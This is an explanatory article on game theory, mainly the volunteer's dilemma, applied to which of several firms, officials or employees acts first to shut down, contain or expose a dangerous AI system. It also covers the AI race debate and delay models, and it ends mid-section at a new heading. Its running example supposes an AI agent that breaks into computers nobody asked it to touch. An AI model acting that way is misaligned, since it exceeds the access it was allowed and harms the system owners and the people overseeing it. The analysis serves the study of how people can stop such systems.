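# The volunteer's dilemma in acting first against a dangerous AI system

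## The volunteer's dilemma and when it fits action against an AI system

The volunteer's dilemma is a game in which one person's sacrifice is enough to benefit everyone, but each person would rather someone else made it. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The dilemma can arise when an AI system becomes dangerous and several companies, officials or employees could each stop it.

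Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by running programs and using online accounts, starts breaking into computers that nobody asked it to touch. Any one of three firms can cut it off. One sells access to the underlying model, another rents out the servers the agent runs on, and the third provides its internet connection. Cutting the agent off means suspending a service at short notice, so whichever firm does it will lose customers to competitors. Say that each firm will lose $10 million to lawsuits and repairs if nobody stops the agent, and that the firm that stops it will lose $3 million in business.

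Stopping the agent before anyone else has is the first action. Each firm able to take it is a potential actor, and the number of potential actors, n, is three. Write b for the benefit (10) and c for the cost of acting (3), with b greater than c. A firm then receives:

- b, or 10, if another firm acts and it does not;
- b − c, or 7, if it acts itself;
- 0 if nobody acts.

If two firms act at the same moment, both bear the cost and end up with 7. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperation among language models, uses the same payoff rule and notes that extra volunteers only duplicate the cost. The benefit here is an avoided loss rather than a prize, but the game is the same because, as *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) points out, one can count either the harm from lacking the good or the gain from having it.

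### Equilibrium and free riding

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, because neither friend would then go to the other shop alone. The theory does not determine which shop they choose.

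The three firms are in a similar position. It is not an equilibrium for no firm to act, since any firm could raise its own payoff from 0 to 7 by acting. Nor is it an equilibrium for two firms to act, since either could raise its payoff from 7 to 10 by stopping. When exactly one firm acts, no firm gains by changing its choice, because the firm that acts would fall from 7 to 0 by backing out and each of the others would fall from 10 to 7 by joining in. That gives three equilibria, which differ only in which firm acts. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Koh, Kumar and Goh, 2024) shows that even when volunteers split the burden of acting, a game with n players has exactly n equilibria in which nobody chooses at random, each with a single volunteer.

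So the firms know that one of them should act, but the payoffs don't determine which. Archetti (2009) observes in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* that these equilibria work only if the players decide in advance who will volunteer and when. Without such an agreement, the players still have a mixed equilibrium, in which they choose at random with probabilities that leave each indifferent between acting and not acting. Each then stays out with probability (c/b)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>, which rises with n.

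A firm that leaves it to others to stop a dangerous agent is free riding, or enjoying a benefit that others provide. This is possible because stopping the agent is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. *Let George Do It*, an economics paper, quotes Mancur Olson's 1965 conclusion that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann later reduced the problem to one choice per player in the game's founding paper, *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). He connected it to diffusion of responsibility, described by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, in which each person feels less responsible for acting when more people could act. Diekmann concluded that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can talk freely beforehand.

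The standard theory predicts that as a group grows, each player becomes less likely to act, and it also becomes less likely that anyone will act. Experiments tend to support the first prediction but typically fail to support the second, according to a short summary in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025).

### Games that look similar

People who write about AI often use a related game instead, usually the prisoner's dilemma. Small changes to the example produce each of the main related games. The table uses two of the firms, with b at 10 and c at 3, and shows one firm's payoff.

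| Game | What changes | Both act | It acts alone | Only the other acts | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Nothing | 7 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Chicken | Firms that act together split the cost | 8.5 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each act protects only the other firm | 7 | −3 | 10 | 0 |
| Threshold game | Both firms must act to stop the agent | 7 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, not acting is best whatever the other player does. If the other firm acts, staying out brings 10 instead of 7, and if it does not, staying out brings 0 instead of −3. Both firms therefore stay out and get 0, although they could have had 7 each. The volunteer's dilemma has no dominant choice, because a firm that expects the other to do nothing is better off acting. In a story of Diekmann's that Archetti retells, each member of a group will serve ten years in prison unless at least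 one confesses, in which case whoever confesses serves one year and the rest go free. A prisoner who was sure that the others would stay silent would confess. Archetti thinks it misleading to treat every social dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma. The story supports this view, because the prisoners' difficulty is guessing what the others will do, and a prisoner who guesses right has no reason to regret a selfish choice.

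Chicken is much closer to the volunteer's dilemma. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Players rank the outcomes in almost the same order in both games. The best is for the other to give way, and the worst is for neither to. Archetti calls the two-player volunteer's dilemma equivalent to chicken. In the usual version of chicken, however, giving way together is better than giving way alone, while a volunteer who bears the full cost gains nothing if the other volunteers too. Koh, Kumar and Goh get the usual version exactly by letting volunteers share the cost. A firm about to cut off the agent would therefore want the other firm to join it in chicken, but would be indifferent in the volunteer's dilemma. In either game, a firm that can convincingly rule out acting leaves the job to the other.

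In a threshold game, the benefit arrives only if enough actors act. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* defines the game for groups of any size: the benefit arrives if at least k people volunteer, and each volunteer loses c whether or not it arrives. When k is one, this is the ordinary volunteer's dilemma. When k is two or more, a lone volunteer loses c and gets nothing in return, which is the worst result in the game. Nobody acting then becomes an equilibrium, and each player's fear is that too few others will act, rather than that someone else would have acted anyway.

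### Three conditions, and four kinds of action

An AI case is a volunteer's dilemma if one act is enough, nobody can be excluded from the benefit, and each actor would act if it were alone. If one act is not enough, the actors are in a threshold game instead. If a firm can keep the benefit to itself, for instance by blocking the agent from only its own computers, each firm protects itself and cannot free ride on the others.

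The requirement that each actor would act if alone is the easiest to overlook. It means that b must be greater than c for that actor, and only the actor's own losses count toward b. If cutting off the agent cost a firm $12 million in business and saved it only $10 million, the firm would not act even if no other firm could. The three firms together would still lose $30 million, and the public perhaps far more. When c exceeds b for a firm, not acting is its best choice whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and agreeing on whose turn it is will not help unless someone also changes the payoffs.

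Shutdown fits the volunteer's dilemma when each potential actor controls something the system needs to run, but not once copies run on machines that none of them controls. Containment leaves the system running but removes its network access, accounts or tools. It fits when any one actor can close every route out, and becomes a threshold game when each actor controls a different route. Exposure fits if one credible disclosure is enough to make others intervene, though c may be well above b for an employee who would lose a career by speaking. A voluntary pause, in which a company stops training more capable models, normally does not fit because its rivals can continue training theirs.

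Statements from the AI industry support the last of these judgments. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international way of slowing AI development. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the signatories said competitive pressure kept any single company from slowing down alone. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which it could do by itself. But he wrote that limits on the pace of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that even a slowdown by every US company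 would probably not be enough, because he thinks safety requires many years of slower work and the US lead over China is nowhere near that long.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In 2026 people disagreed about which game a pause is, if it is not a volunteer's dilemma. Axios called the problem a "classic prisoner's dilemma". *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, also starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that game, cooperation would bring the most growth, but both states end up sabotaging each other.

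A philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Ikaxas objected in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The post's model has two sides that each choose whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to such an AI costs W. With probability q the winner loses control, which costs both sides D. If neither side builds, both get 0. The other payoffs follow:

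- a side that builds alone gets (1 − q)W − qD;
- if both build, each is equally likely to win, so W cancels out and each expects −qD;
- a side that pauses alone gets −(1 − q)W − qD.

Building alone beats a joint pause only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, that is, when q is below W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that point and a stag hunt above it. In the stag hunt, a two-player relative of the threshold game, each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds, and both like the joint pause best. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at a 10% chance of losing control, and if the two are equally large, it changes at 50%.

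The argument has earlier and more elaborate versions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) had already called the race a "trust dilemma" with two equilibria, and *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Roussel and colleagues are more guarded. In their model, the game depends on how bad a loss of control would be, how far apart the two states are and how much the winner gains. They grant that the range of conditions allowing a stable pause currently looks small. In the model, racing is the only equilibrium when the states are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear catastrophe.

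A race may pose no dilemma from one round to the next. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players each earn 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Economists call this ordering Deadlock, since the players have no reason to wish they had both been careful. Only the risk of losing everything at the end of the race changes that. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety is better for both once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

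Much of this dispute depends on numbers that nobody has measured, above all the chance of losing control and the harm that would follow. But Ikaxas's reply to the prisoner's dilemma does not make the race a volunteer's dilemma. If W is 10, D is 90 and q is 20%, the game is a stag hunt. A side that pauses alone expects −26, while each side expects −18 if both race. Pausing alone is therefore the worst result, whereas in a volunteer's dilemma acting alone is better than nobody acting. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leading state pauses while the one behind keeps racing. The leading state then resembles a lone volunteer, except that the state behind is still building the dangerous system.

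A pause comes closer to the volunteer's dilemma if it can lead other companies to pause too. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops training first and resumes if the others do not follow. If one such pause were enough to make the others follow, all of them would gain from it, but each would still prefer that a competitor stop first.

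## Why each actor is less likely to act when more could

Suppose several firms could each cut off the dangerous agent, all have the same b and c, and must choose simultaneously, without communicating. Because the firms are identical, the usual prediction is the mixed equilibrium, the only one in which they all follow the same rule. The result goes back to Diekmann. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a chapter of a game theory textbook, derives it for witnesses to a crime who would each like someone else to phone the police.

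### The probability that nobody acts

Let q be the probability that a firm does not act. Acting brings b − c for certain, while staying out brings b, or 0 if the other n − 1 firms all stay out too. They do so with probability q<sup>n−1</sup>, so staying out is worth b(1 − q<sup>n−1</sup>) on average. A firm will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q<sup>n−1</sup>)

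This simplifies to q<sup>n−1</sup> = c/b, so q = (c/b)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>. The probability that none of the n firms acts is q<sup>n</sup>, or (c/b)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>.

As n rises, each firm becomes more likely to stay out because others could act instead, and the chance that nobody acts also rises. For any one firm, the chance that all the others stay out is always c/b, however many others there are. If that chance were lower, every firm would prefer to stay out, and if it were higher, every firm would prefer to act. The chance that nobody acts is therefore c/b multiplied by the firm's own probability of staying out, which rises with n.

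The table shows the results when c/b is 0.2, for instance when the agent would cost each firm $10 million and cutting it off costs $2 million. A lone firm always acts, because b is greater than c.

| Potential actors (n) | Each one acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 55.3% | 8.9% | 33.2% | 57.9% |
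| 5 | 33.1% | 13.4% | 33.1% | 53.5% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32.7% | 50.5% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 19.4% | 32.3% | 48.3% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises quickly at first and then levels off just below c/b, which is 20% here. Kwak, Lees and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, give the equivalent limit for the chance that somebody acts, which approaches 1 − c/b. At this ratio, even thousands of potential actors would stop the agent only about four times in five. A higher cost makes failure more common. In the original example of the three firms, where c/b is 0.3, nobody acts 16% of the time. For the same ratio, Archetti gives 9% for two actors, 26% for ten and 29% for fifty.

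The failures come entirely from how the firms respond to one another. If each of ten firms still acted 80% of the time, as it would if there were only two, all ten would stay out about once in ten million cases.

A mixed equilibrium can describe companies even though they don't decide at random whether to suspend a customer. Each individual may always make the same choice, with the probabilities describing how common each choice is in the population. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* applies this interpretation to car mechanics and their customers. A firm that doesn't know which kind of firm it is dealing with faces the same odds as if the other firm chose at random.

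Psychologists explain the weaker response of larger groups by diffusion of responsibility, fear of embarrassment if help turns out to be unnecessary, and people's tendency to take others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. The chapter points out that the game predicts this weaker response without any of these factors, even when b and c are the same at every group size. The psychologists could still be right. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) observes that a game with a single simultaneous choice cannot separate people who no longer feel responsible from people who would help but hope that someone else will.

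### Expected payoffs and wasted effort

Even with ten firms, two or more act in about half of all cases, and each pays the full cost although one would have been enough. In every group in the table with more than one firm, an average of 1.6 to 1.7 firms act. The number varies from one occasion to the next, so the same group can waste effort once and then do nothing the next time.

Each firm's expected payoff is b − c, here $8 million, for every n, because acting always brings b − c and each firm is indifferent between acting and staying out. With two firms, the agent is stopped 96% of the time, which is worth $9.6 million to each, and each spends $1.6 million on average. With ten, each spends only $0.3 million on average, but the benefit falls to $8.3 million because it is more likely that no firm acts. The lower spending exactly offsets the added risk, so a firm gains nothing from having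 nine others that could act.

If the ten firms could instead draw lots and rely on the loser to act, each would expect b − c/n, or $9.8 million. Together they would expect $98 million instead of $80 million. Of the $18 million difference, $16.4 million comes from cases in which nobody acts and only $1.6 million from duplicated effort. With two firms the difference is $2 million, and duplicated effort accounts for more than half of it. As the group grows, failure to act comes to account for much more of the loss than duplicated effort does.

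Diekmann considered superrationality as a way out. A superrational player chooses the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. For ten firms, that rule is to act with a probability of about 35%. The chance that nobody acts would then be only 1.3%, and each firm would expect about $9.2 million. But this is not an equilibrium. If a firm trusted the other nine to follow the rule, it would see only a 2% chance that all nine would stay out. It would have to spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $0.2 million, so it would stay out as well.

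Diekmann also noted that the mixed equilibrium gives players no more than they could get by always acting. This matters to cautious firms, because a firm that always acts is certain of its $8 million, while one that stays out might get nothing. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, studies players with some ambiguity aversion, a dislike of choices whose odds are unknown. In small groups of such players, the chance that someone acts may still fall as the group grows, but in larger groups some players always act and others never do, so someone is certain to act.

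Some people would also rather do a good deed themselves than have someone else do it. In an experiment reported in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), between 15% and 36% of participants behaved this way, depending on the cost and on whether they received public credit. Suppose that 15% of potential actors always act, that nobody knows which ones they are, and that c/b is still 0.2 for the rest. In groups of up to ten, the rest act less often, by just enough to keep the chance of failure the same as it would be without the 15%. In groups larger than ten, the rest never act, and failure becomes rarer as n rises because larger groups are more likely to include someone who always acts. With twenty actors, the chance that nobody acts is 3.9%. Larger groups therefore do worse only if few people would act regardless. Companies may or may not have such people in positions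 where they can act.

### Equilibria in which exactly one firm acts

The n equilibria in which one firm acts alone are better for the group. The firm that acts gets b − c, the same as its expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium, and all the others get b. No firm is worse off, someone always stops the agent, and only one firm bears the cost. If the situation recurs, the firms can also take turns acting. Archetti gives the example of Florida scrub jays, which live in family groups and take turns watching for predators with little overlap.

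The difficulty is getting the firms to settle on the same equilibrium. If the firm selling access to the model expects the server company to act, the server company expects the internet provider to act, and the internet provider expects the model seller to act, then all three wait and nobody stops the agent, even though each firm is doing what some equilibrium requires of it.

A visible difference between the actors can solve this problem. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* gives the example of a norm that the oldest witness phones the police. The norm is stable because the oldest witness knows that nobody else will call. A known difference in how much each actor would lose by acting can serve the same purpose. Witnesses who are alike, or who don't know how they differ, cannot use such a rule.

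Experience can also help actors coordinate. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, study repeated games in which all players want the same thing but do not know how their partners will choose among several equilibria, which limits how well they can coordinate. In some of the examples, the players use precedents as focal points, meaning solutions that stand out to everyone. The firms have a harder problem because they also disagree about who should act. A firm that stopped the last dangerous agent might not want its action to become a precedent.

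Experience can also fail to help. The simplest learning rule in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* is that each player expects the others to repeat their last choice. If exactly one firm acted last time, the same firm keeps acting under this rule. If no firm acted, all of them act the next time, none the time after, and so on indefinitely. The chapter leaves open whether players with no experience of a game will reach any equilibrium, including the mixed one. The percentages in the table are therefore more a benchmark than a forecast for the first serious emergency of its kind.

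### Catastrophic losses and doubtful dangers

One might object that a ratio of 0.2 is far too high for a dangerous AI system, and that the volunteer's dilemma would hardly matter at a much lower one. If the system could destroy a company, b might be a hundred times c. The chance that nobody acts would then be 0.01% with two actors and 0.6% with ten, and it would stay below 1% however many there were.

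The objection assumes that every actor is sure of the danger. Often an actor will see only unusual network traffic, or a test result that could have an innocent explanation. Suppose each actor assigns probability p to the danger being real. Acting costs c for certain but avoids the loss only if the danger is real, so its expected benefit is pb and the ratio becomes c/(pb). With b at 100c and p at 5%, the ratio is again 0.2, and the table applies unchanged. Ten actors would all stay out 16.7% of the time, about 28 times as often as if they were certain. They would do so just as often when the danger was real, because they could not tell the difference. If p fell below 1%, the expected benefit would be less than c, and even a lone actor would do nothing.

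Two of the psychologists' explanations raise the ratio further. The first is the embarrassment of a false alarm. If a firm that cut off a harmless agent lost a further c through damaged trust, its expected cost of acting at p = 5% would be 1.95c. The ratio would be 0.39, and ten actors would all stay out 35% of the time. The second is the tendency to read other people's calm as evidence of safety. If actors lower p from 5% to 2% because nobody has reacted so far, the ratio rises to 0.5, and ten actors all stay out 46% of the time.

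Actors can reduce their doubt by investigating, but that takes effort and the results benefit everyone who hears them, so each may leave it to the others. In the model of *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, voters put effort into checking a fact and share what they find with their contacts. When voters have more contacts, they become better informed about facts that are easy to check and worse informed about facts that are hard to check. If AI incidents work the same way, a large group of potential actors might quickly learn which accounts an agent had used but remain unsure whether its developer had lost control of it.

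The objection also equates b with the size of the catastrophe, but b is only the actor's own loss. If a disaster would do 1,000c of harm worldwide and a firm would bear 0.5% of it, the firm's b is 5c and c/b is 0.2, even if the firm is certain of the danger. A firm also cannot lose more than it owns, so its financial b stops growing once the disaster is big enough to bankrupt it. Its managers may have more to lose if they fear for their own lives. The objection is therefore convincing when the decision-makers have clear evidence and are themselves in serious danger, but much weaker when the evidence is ambiguous or most of the harm would fall on others.

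### People who cannot act

Most of the people whom a dangerous AI system might harm cannot shut it down, contain it or expose it, so they never bear the cost of acting but lose when nobody acts. Suppose that the agent would cost the public $100 million if nobody stops it, in addition to the firms' own losses. With c/b at 0.2, the public's expected loss is zero if one firm can stop the agent, $4 million if two can and $16.7 million if ten can, and it approaches $20 million as n grows. Each firm expects to lose $8 million in every case, so the firms have no reason to mind when more of them become able to act, even though the public is worse off.

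Kwak and colleagues simulated 100 people leaving a room, in which injured people could not act and uninjured people decided according to the volunteer's dilemma whether to help anyone injured nearby. In the runs they illustrate, with 15 people injured, everyone got out when the cost of helping was a tenth of the benefit, but some injured people stayed behind when it was a fifth. The simulation shows what the formula implies in a crowd, but it is not evidence about real evacuees, because the program used the formula to decide who would help.

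Campos-Mercade derives a similar prediction for a victim who loses more the longer nobody helps, although victims in larger groups fared better in his experiment. In his model, the game is a volunteer's dilemma, and the prediction applies, only if bystanders care enough about the victim that each would help if nobody else did. A bystander with no concern for the victim gains nothing by helping and never helps, whatever the size of the group.

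A company's b likewise includes harm to the public only if the company cares about that harm or has to pay for it. If liability for the public's losses raised each company's b from $10 million to $20 million, the chance that none of ten companies would act would fall from 16.7% to 7.7%.

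## Delay: waiting for someone else to act first

In the simultaneous game, each firm has one chance to act and cannot see what the others do. If a dangerous agent runs for days, each firm can check whether anyone has stopped it and then decide again whether to act. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) distinguishes these two situations. When actors can observe one another, each chooses how long to wait for someone else to act, and everyone keeps losing something until someone does.

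Waiting for someone else to act first is a waiting game, or war of attrition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1974 to describe contests between animals. In the volunteer's version, the game ends as soon as one actor gives in and acts first.

### How long actors hold out

Suppose the agent costs each firm $1 million a day (d) while it runs, and cutting it off costs the firm that does it $12 million. The firms are identical and know both numbers. The daily loss stays the same until one of them acts, and the others see at once when it does. A lone firm would act immediately, since waiting would only add to its losses.

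With several firms, each compares acting now with waiting a little longer. Let r be a firm's daily rate of acting, so that over a short time t, measured in days, it acts with a probability of about rt. A firm that waits for that long loses dt. It saves c if one of the other n − 1 firms acts in the meantime, which happens with a probability of about (n − 1)rt. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, a set of lecture notes, makes the same comparison for two players. A firm is indifferent when

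d = (n − 1)rc

This gives r = d/((n − 1)c). The n firms together act at the rate nr, so the mean delay before the first one acts is 1/(nr) = (n − 1)c/(nd).

| Potential actors (n) | Each one's daily rate of acting | Mean delay | Nobody has acted after 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acts at once | 0 days | 0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 6 days | 14% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 9 days | 26% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 11 days | 34% |

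The mean delay stays below c/d, which is 12 days in this example, however many firms there are. Each firm expects to lose $12 million, the same as if it acted on the first day. With four firms, that is an average of $9 million in damage plus a one-in-four chance of paying the $12 million. Twelve firms together lose $144 million on average, although any one of them could have prevented the damage by paying $12 million at the start.

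The shutdown cost c and the daily loss d affect the delay only through their ratio. If a fine raised each firm's daily loss to $2 million, four firms would wait 4.5 days on average instead of 9. Halving the cost of the shutdown instead would have the same effect.

As in the simultaneous game, there are also equilibria in which one firm acts at once and the others never do. The table describes identical firms that have no way to settle on one of these equilibria. It may overstate how long people hold out, since *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2007) found that participants in laboratory wars of attrition gave in sooner than the theory predicts.

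Damage from a real incident would probably change over time. *Evolving wars of attrition* (2025) models two opponents whose losses from holding out change unpredictably, with both able to see the changes. Each gives in when conditions reach its own breaking point, and both hold out while conditions stay between the two. Firms in such a game would respond to a visible jump in the damage rather than at a random moment, so an agent whose damage stayed moderate could run for a long time.

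### A disaster that may come first

The danger may also be a single disaster instead of a daily loss. Suppose the agent does no harm until it causes a disaster, which costs each firm b and strikes at a constant daily rate h. The firms know h, and any of them can remove the danger instantly by paying c.

A firm that waits for a short time t now takes a risk of about ht that the disaster strikes, in which case it loses b instead of c. As before, it saves c if another firm acts first. It is indifferent when

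h(b − c) = (n − 1)rc

so that r = h(b − c)/((n − 1)c). Shapira and Eshel, in *On the Volunteer Dilemma I*, derived this rate in 2000 for what they called a pending catastrophe, in which the players risk death instead of money. They took an example from Richard Dawkins, who described penguins hesitating at the water's edge because a seal might be waiting below. If one penguin dives in, the rest find out whether it is safe.

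The chance that the disaster comes before anyone acts is h/(h + nr). Substituting the value of r turns this into

(n − 1)c/(nb − c)

The table compares this with the chance that nobody acts in the simultaneous game, with c/b again at 0.2.

| Potential actors (n) | Disaster in the simultaneous game | Disaster in the waiting game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 14.3% |
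| 5 | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| 50 | 19.4% | 19.7% |

Disaster becomes more likely when firms can watch one another and change their minds, especially in small groups, because a firm that can still act later has less reason to act now. The firms are no worse off. Each still expects b − c, because they never duplicate a shutdown in the waiting game, and that saving exactly offsets the higher risk of disaster. People outside the firms face the higher risk without sharing in the saving. If a disaster would cost them $100 million, their expected loss with two firms rises from $4 million to $11.1 million.

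The rate h has dropped out of the formula. If the disaster becomes ten times as likely each day, every firm acts ten times as fast, and the chance that the disaster happens before any firm acts stays the same. Shapira and Eshel likewise found that each player's chance of survival depends on neither the threat rate nor the number of players, even if the players die one at a time and the group shrinks as it waits.

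Actors may also wait because the cost of acting is falling, for example while a firm moves its customers to other servers. In Shapira and Eshel's model, nobody acts while that cost falls faster than the expected loss from waiting. With b at $10 million, c at $2 million and a 5% daily risk, each day of waiting adds about $0.4 million in expected losses. If preparation lowers the cost of a shutdown by more than that each day, even a lone firm does better to keep preparing. Firms would act sooner if they expected the cost to rise, for example because the agent was becoming harder to remove.

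### Slow detection and slow response

Fast-moving dangers are no worse than slow ones only if the actors know how fast the danger is and can respond without lag. If two firms believe the daily risk is 1% when it is really 10%, and c/b is 0.2, they act at a combined rate of 8% a day, which would be right for a 1% risk. The disaster then comes first 56% of the time, instead of the 11% expected if they had judged the risk correctly.

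A fixed lag has a similar effect even when everyone knows the risk. Suppose nobody notices the agent until L days after it becomes dangerous, and the waiting game starts only then. The probability that no disaster occurs during the lag is e<sup>−hL</sup>, where e is about 2.718. If P is the chance of disaster once the game has begun, the total chance of disaster is 1 − e<sup>−hL</sup>(1 − P). The table uses a lag of one day.

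| Average time until the disaster, if nobody acts | Two actors | Ten actors |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with no lag | 11% | 18% |
| 100 days | 12% | 19% |
| 10 days | 20% | 26% |
| 1 day | 67% | 70% |

The number of potential actors matters more than the lag when a danger develops slowly, but the lag accounts for nearly all the risk when it develops quickly. In the fast case, reducing the number of potential actors from ten to two would barely help.

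A lag in the response can also stop firms from trying. Suppose that the firms notice the danger at once but a shutdown takes a day, and that a firm pays c even if the disaster strikes before the shutdown is complete. Acting is then worthwhile only if e<sup>−h</sup>b exceeds c. With c/b at 0.2, acting is not worthwhile if the disaster would come, on average, in less than about 15 hours. Even a lone firm would then do nothing, because the shutdown would probably come too late.

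### When nobody knows who could act most cheaply

So far all the actors have been identical. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) assumes that everyone gets the same value from the public good, but that each actor has its own cost of providing it and knows only that cost. In equilibrium, actors with higher costs plan to wait longer, so the actor with the lowest cost moves first. Delay is of some use here because it identifies that actor without anyone having to ask actors about their costs, which they would have a reason to exaggerate.

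Levin gives the rule for how long each actor waits. For example, d could stay at $1 million a day while each firm's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $24 million, which keeps the average at $12 million. A firm whose own cost is $12 million would then plan to wait 4.6 days if there is one other firm, 13.9 days if there are three and 51 days if there are eleven. Although every firm plans to wait longer in a larger group, the mean delay before one acts falls from 4 days with two firms to 3.6 with four and 1.7 with twelve, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm for which acting costs almost nothing.

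The result changes if no firm can act cheaply. When costs range from $9 million to $15 million, with the same average as before, the mean delay rises from 5.5 days with two firms to about 7.7 with four and 8.7 with twelve. In both cases, the mean delay is (n − 1)/(nd) multiplied by the expected lowest cost among the firms. Adding firms therefore shortens the delay only if the expected lowest cost falls fast enough to offset the rise in (n − 1)/n.

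In other models too, uncertainty can reverse the effect of group size. *Preemption contests between groups* (Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg, 2017) studies groups that compete to be first, where one member must bear the cost of the group's move. In larger groups, members with a given cost are more reluctant to act, but the contest may still end earlier. Weesie found that if actors are uncertain enough about one another's costs and benefits, the chance that someone acts may rise with group size.

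Actors may also be unsure whether the others are able to act. *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* (Kambe, 2019) models a meeting that needs one volunteer, where each person may be unable to serve and cannot prove it. When the others stay silent, nobody can tell whether they are holding out or are unable to serve. Everyone who is able to volunteer does so within a finite time, so the waiting can go on forever only if nobody is able. As the meeting goes on, the combined rate of volunteering stays the same or falls.

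In Kambe's model, adding a person to the group raises the chance that someone comes forward at the start, even if the newcomer would probably wait at first. The identical firms in the earlier tables all know that the others can act. If a firm had real doubts about that, adding another party that might be able to act could make a prompt shutdown more likely.

### When the wait has an end

An emergency may have a natural end, after which acting is pointless. In *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) showed that an end date, however distant, can remove the delay completely. Their examples are a crying baby, a dirty shared toilet and a university department without a chair.

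Suppose the agent will stop by itself after 30 days and costs each of three firms $1 million a day until then. Cutting it off costs firm A $6 million, firm B $12 million and firm C $18 million, and all three know this. Acting is worthwhile only if enough days remain to recover the cost, so C will never act after day 12, B after day 18, or A after day 24.

We can find the outcome by working backward from day 18. If nobody has acted by then, A knows that no other firm will, so it acts at once to avoid further losses. Shortly before day 18, B would rather wait for A than pay $12 million. A can infer this, so it has no reason to wait for B and acts then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, so A acts on the first day and the other firms never act.

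In general, the volunteer is the actor that would remain willing to act the longest. Other things being equal, this is the actor that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, is the most impatient, or would benefit for the longest time. Bilodeau and Slivinski expect, for example, that professors close to retirement are less likely to volunteer as department chair. They also found that who the others think would do the job best makes no difference, as long as everyone would still rather leave it to someone else.

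Weesie reached a similar conclusion in an earlier model (1993) that has no fixed end date. According to Shi's *Essays in Applied Game Theory* (2026), the benefit of acting in this model declines over time. Identical players act at random times, but if the players differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost volunteers.

These results require each actor to know the others' costs and when each of them would give up, and to trust the others to reason through the whole chain. *Volunteering a Public Service* reports an experiment in which participants did not treat the predicted outcome as the obvious way to play. Companies keep the cost of a shutdown private, and nobody can say in advance when a dangerous agent will stop being dangerous. The theory is more useful for showing why a widely known difference between actors can prevent delay than for predicting that somebody will act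 on the first day.

A deadline set by an authority works differently, because the task doesn't disappear when time runs out. In *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath, 2011), two people can wait until a fixed date, when a random draw decides which of them must act. Close to that date, each does better to wait for the draw than to volunteer. If c is $12 million and d is $1 million a day, a firm that waits for the draw has an expected cost of acting of only $6 million. The $6 million it saves is more than the cost of waiting through the last six days, so neither of two firms will act in that time.

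If the deadline is six days away or less, both firms wait for it. If it is further away, they may act before it, but the mean delay is still six days, the same as with no deadline. The authority therefore speeds up the first action only by setting a deadline less than six days away.

### Actors who put off costs

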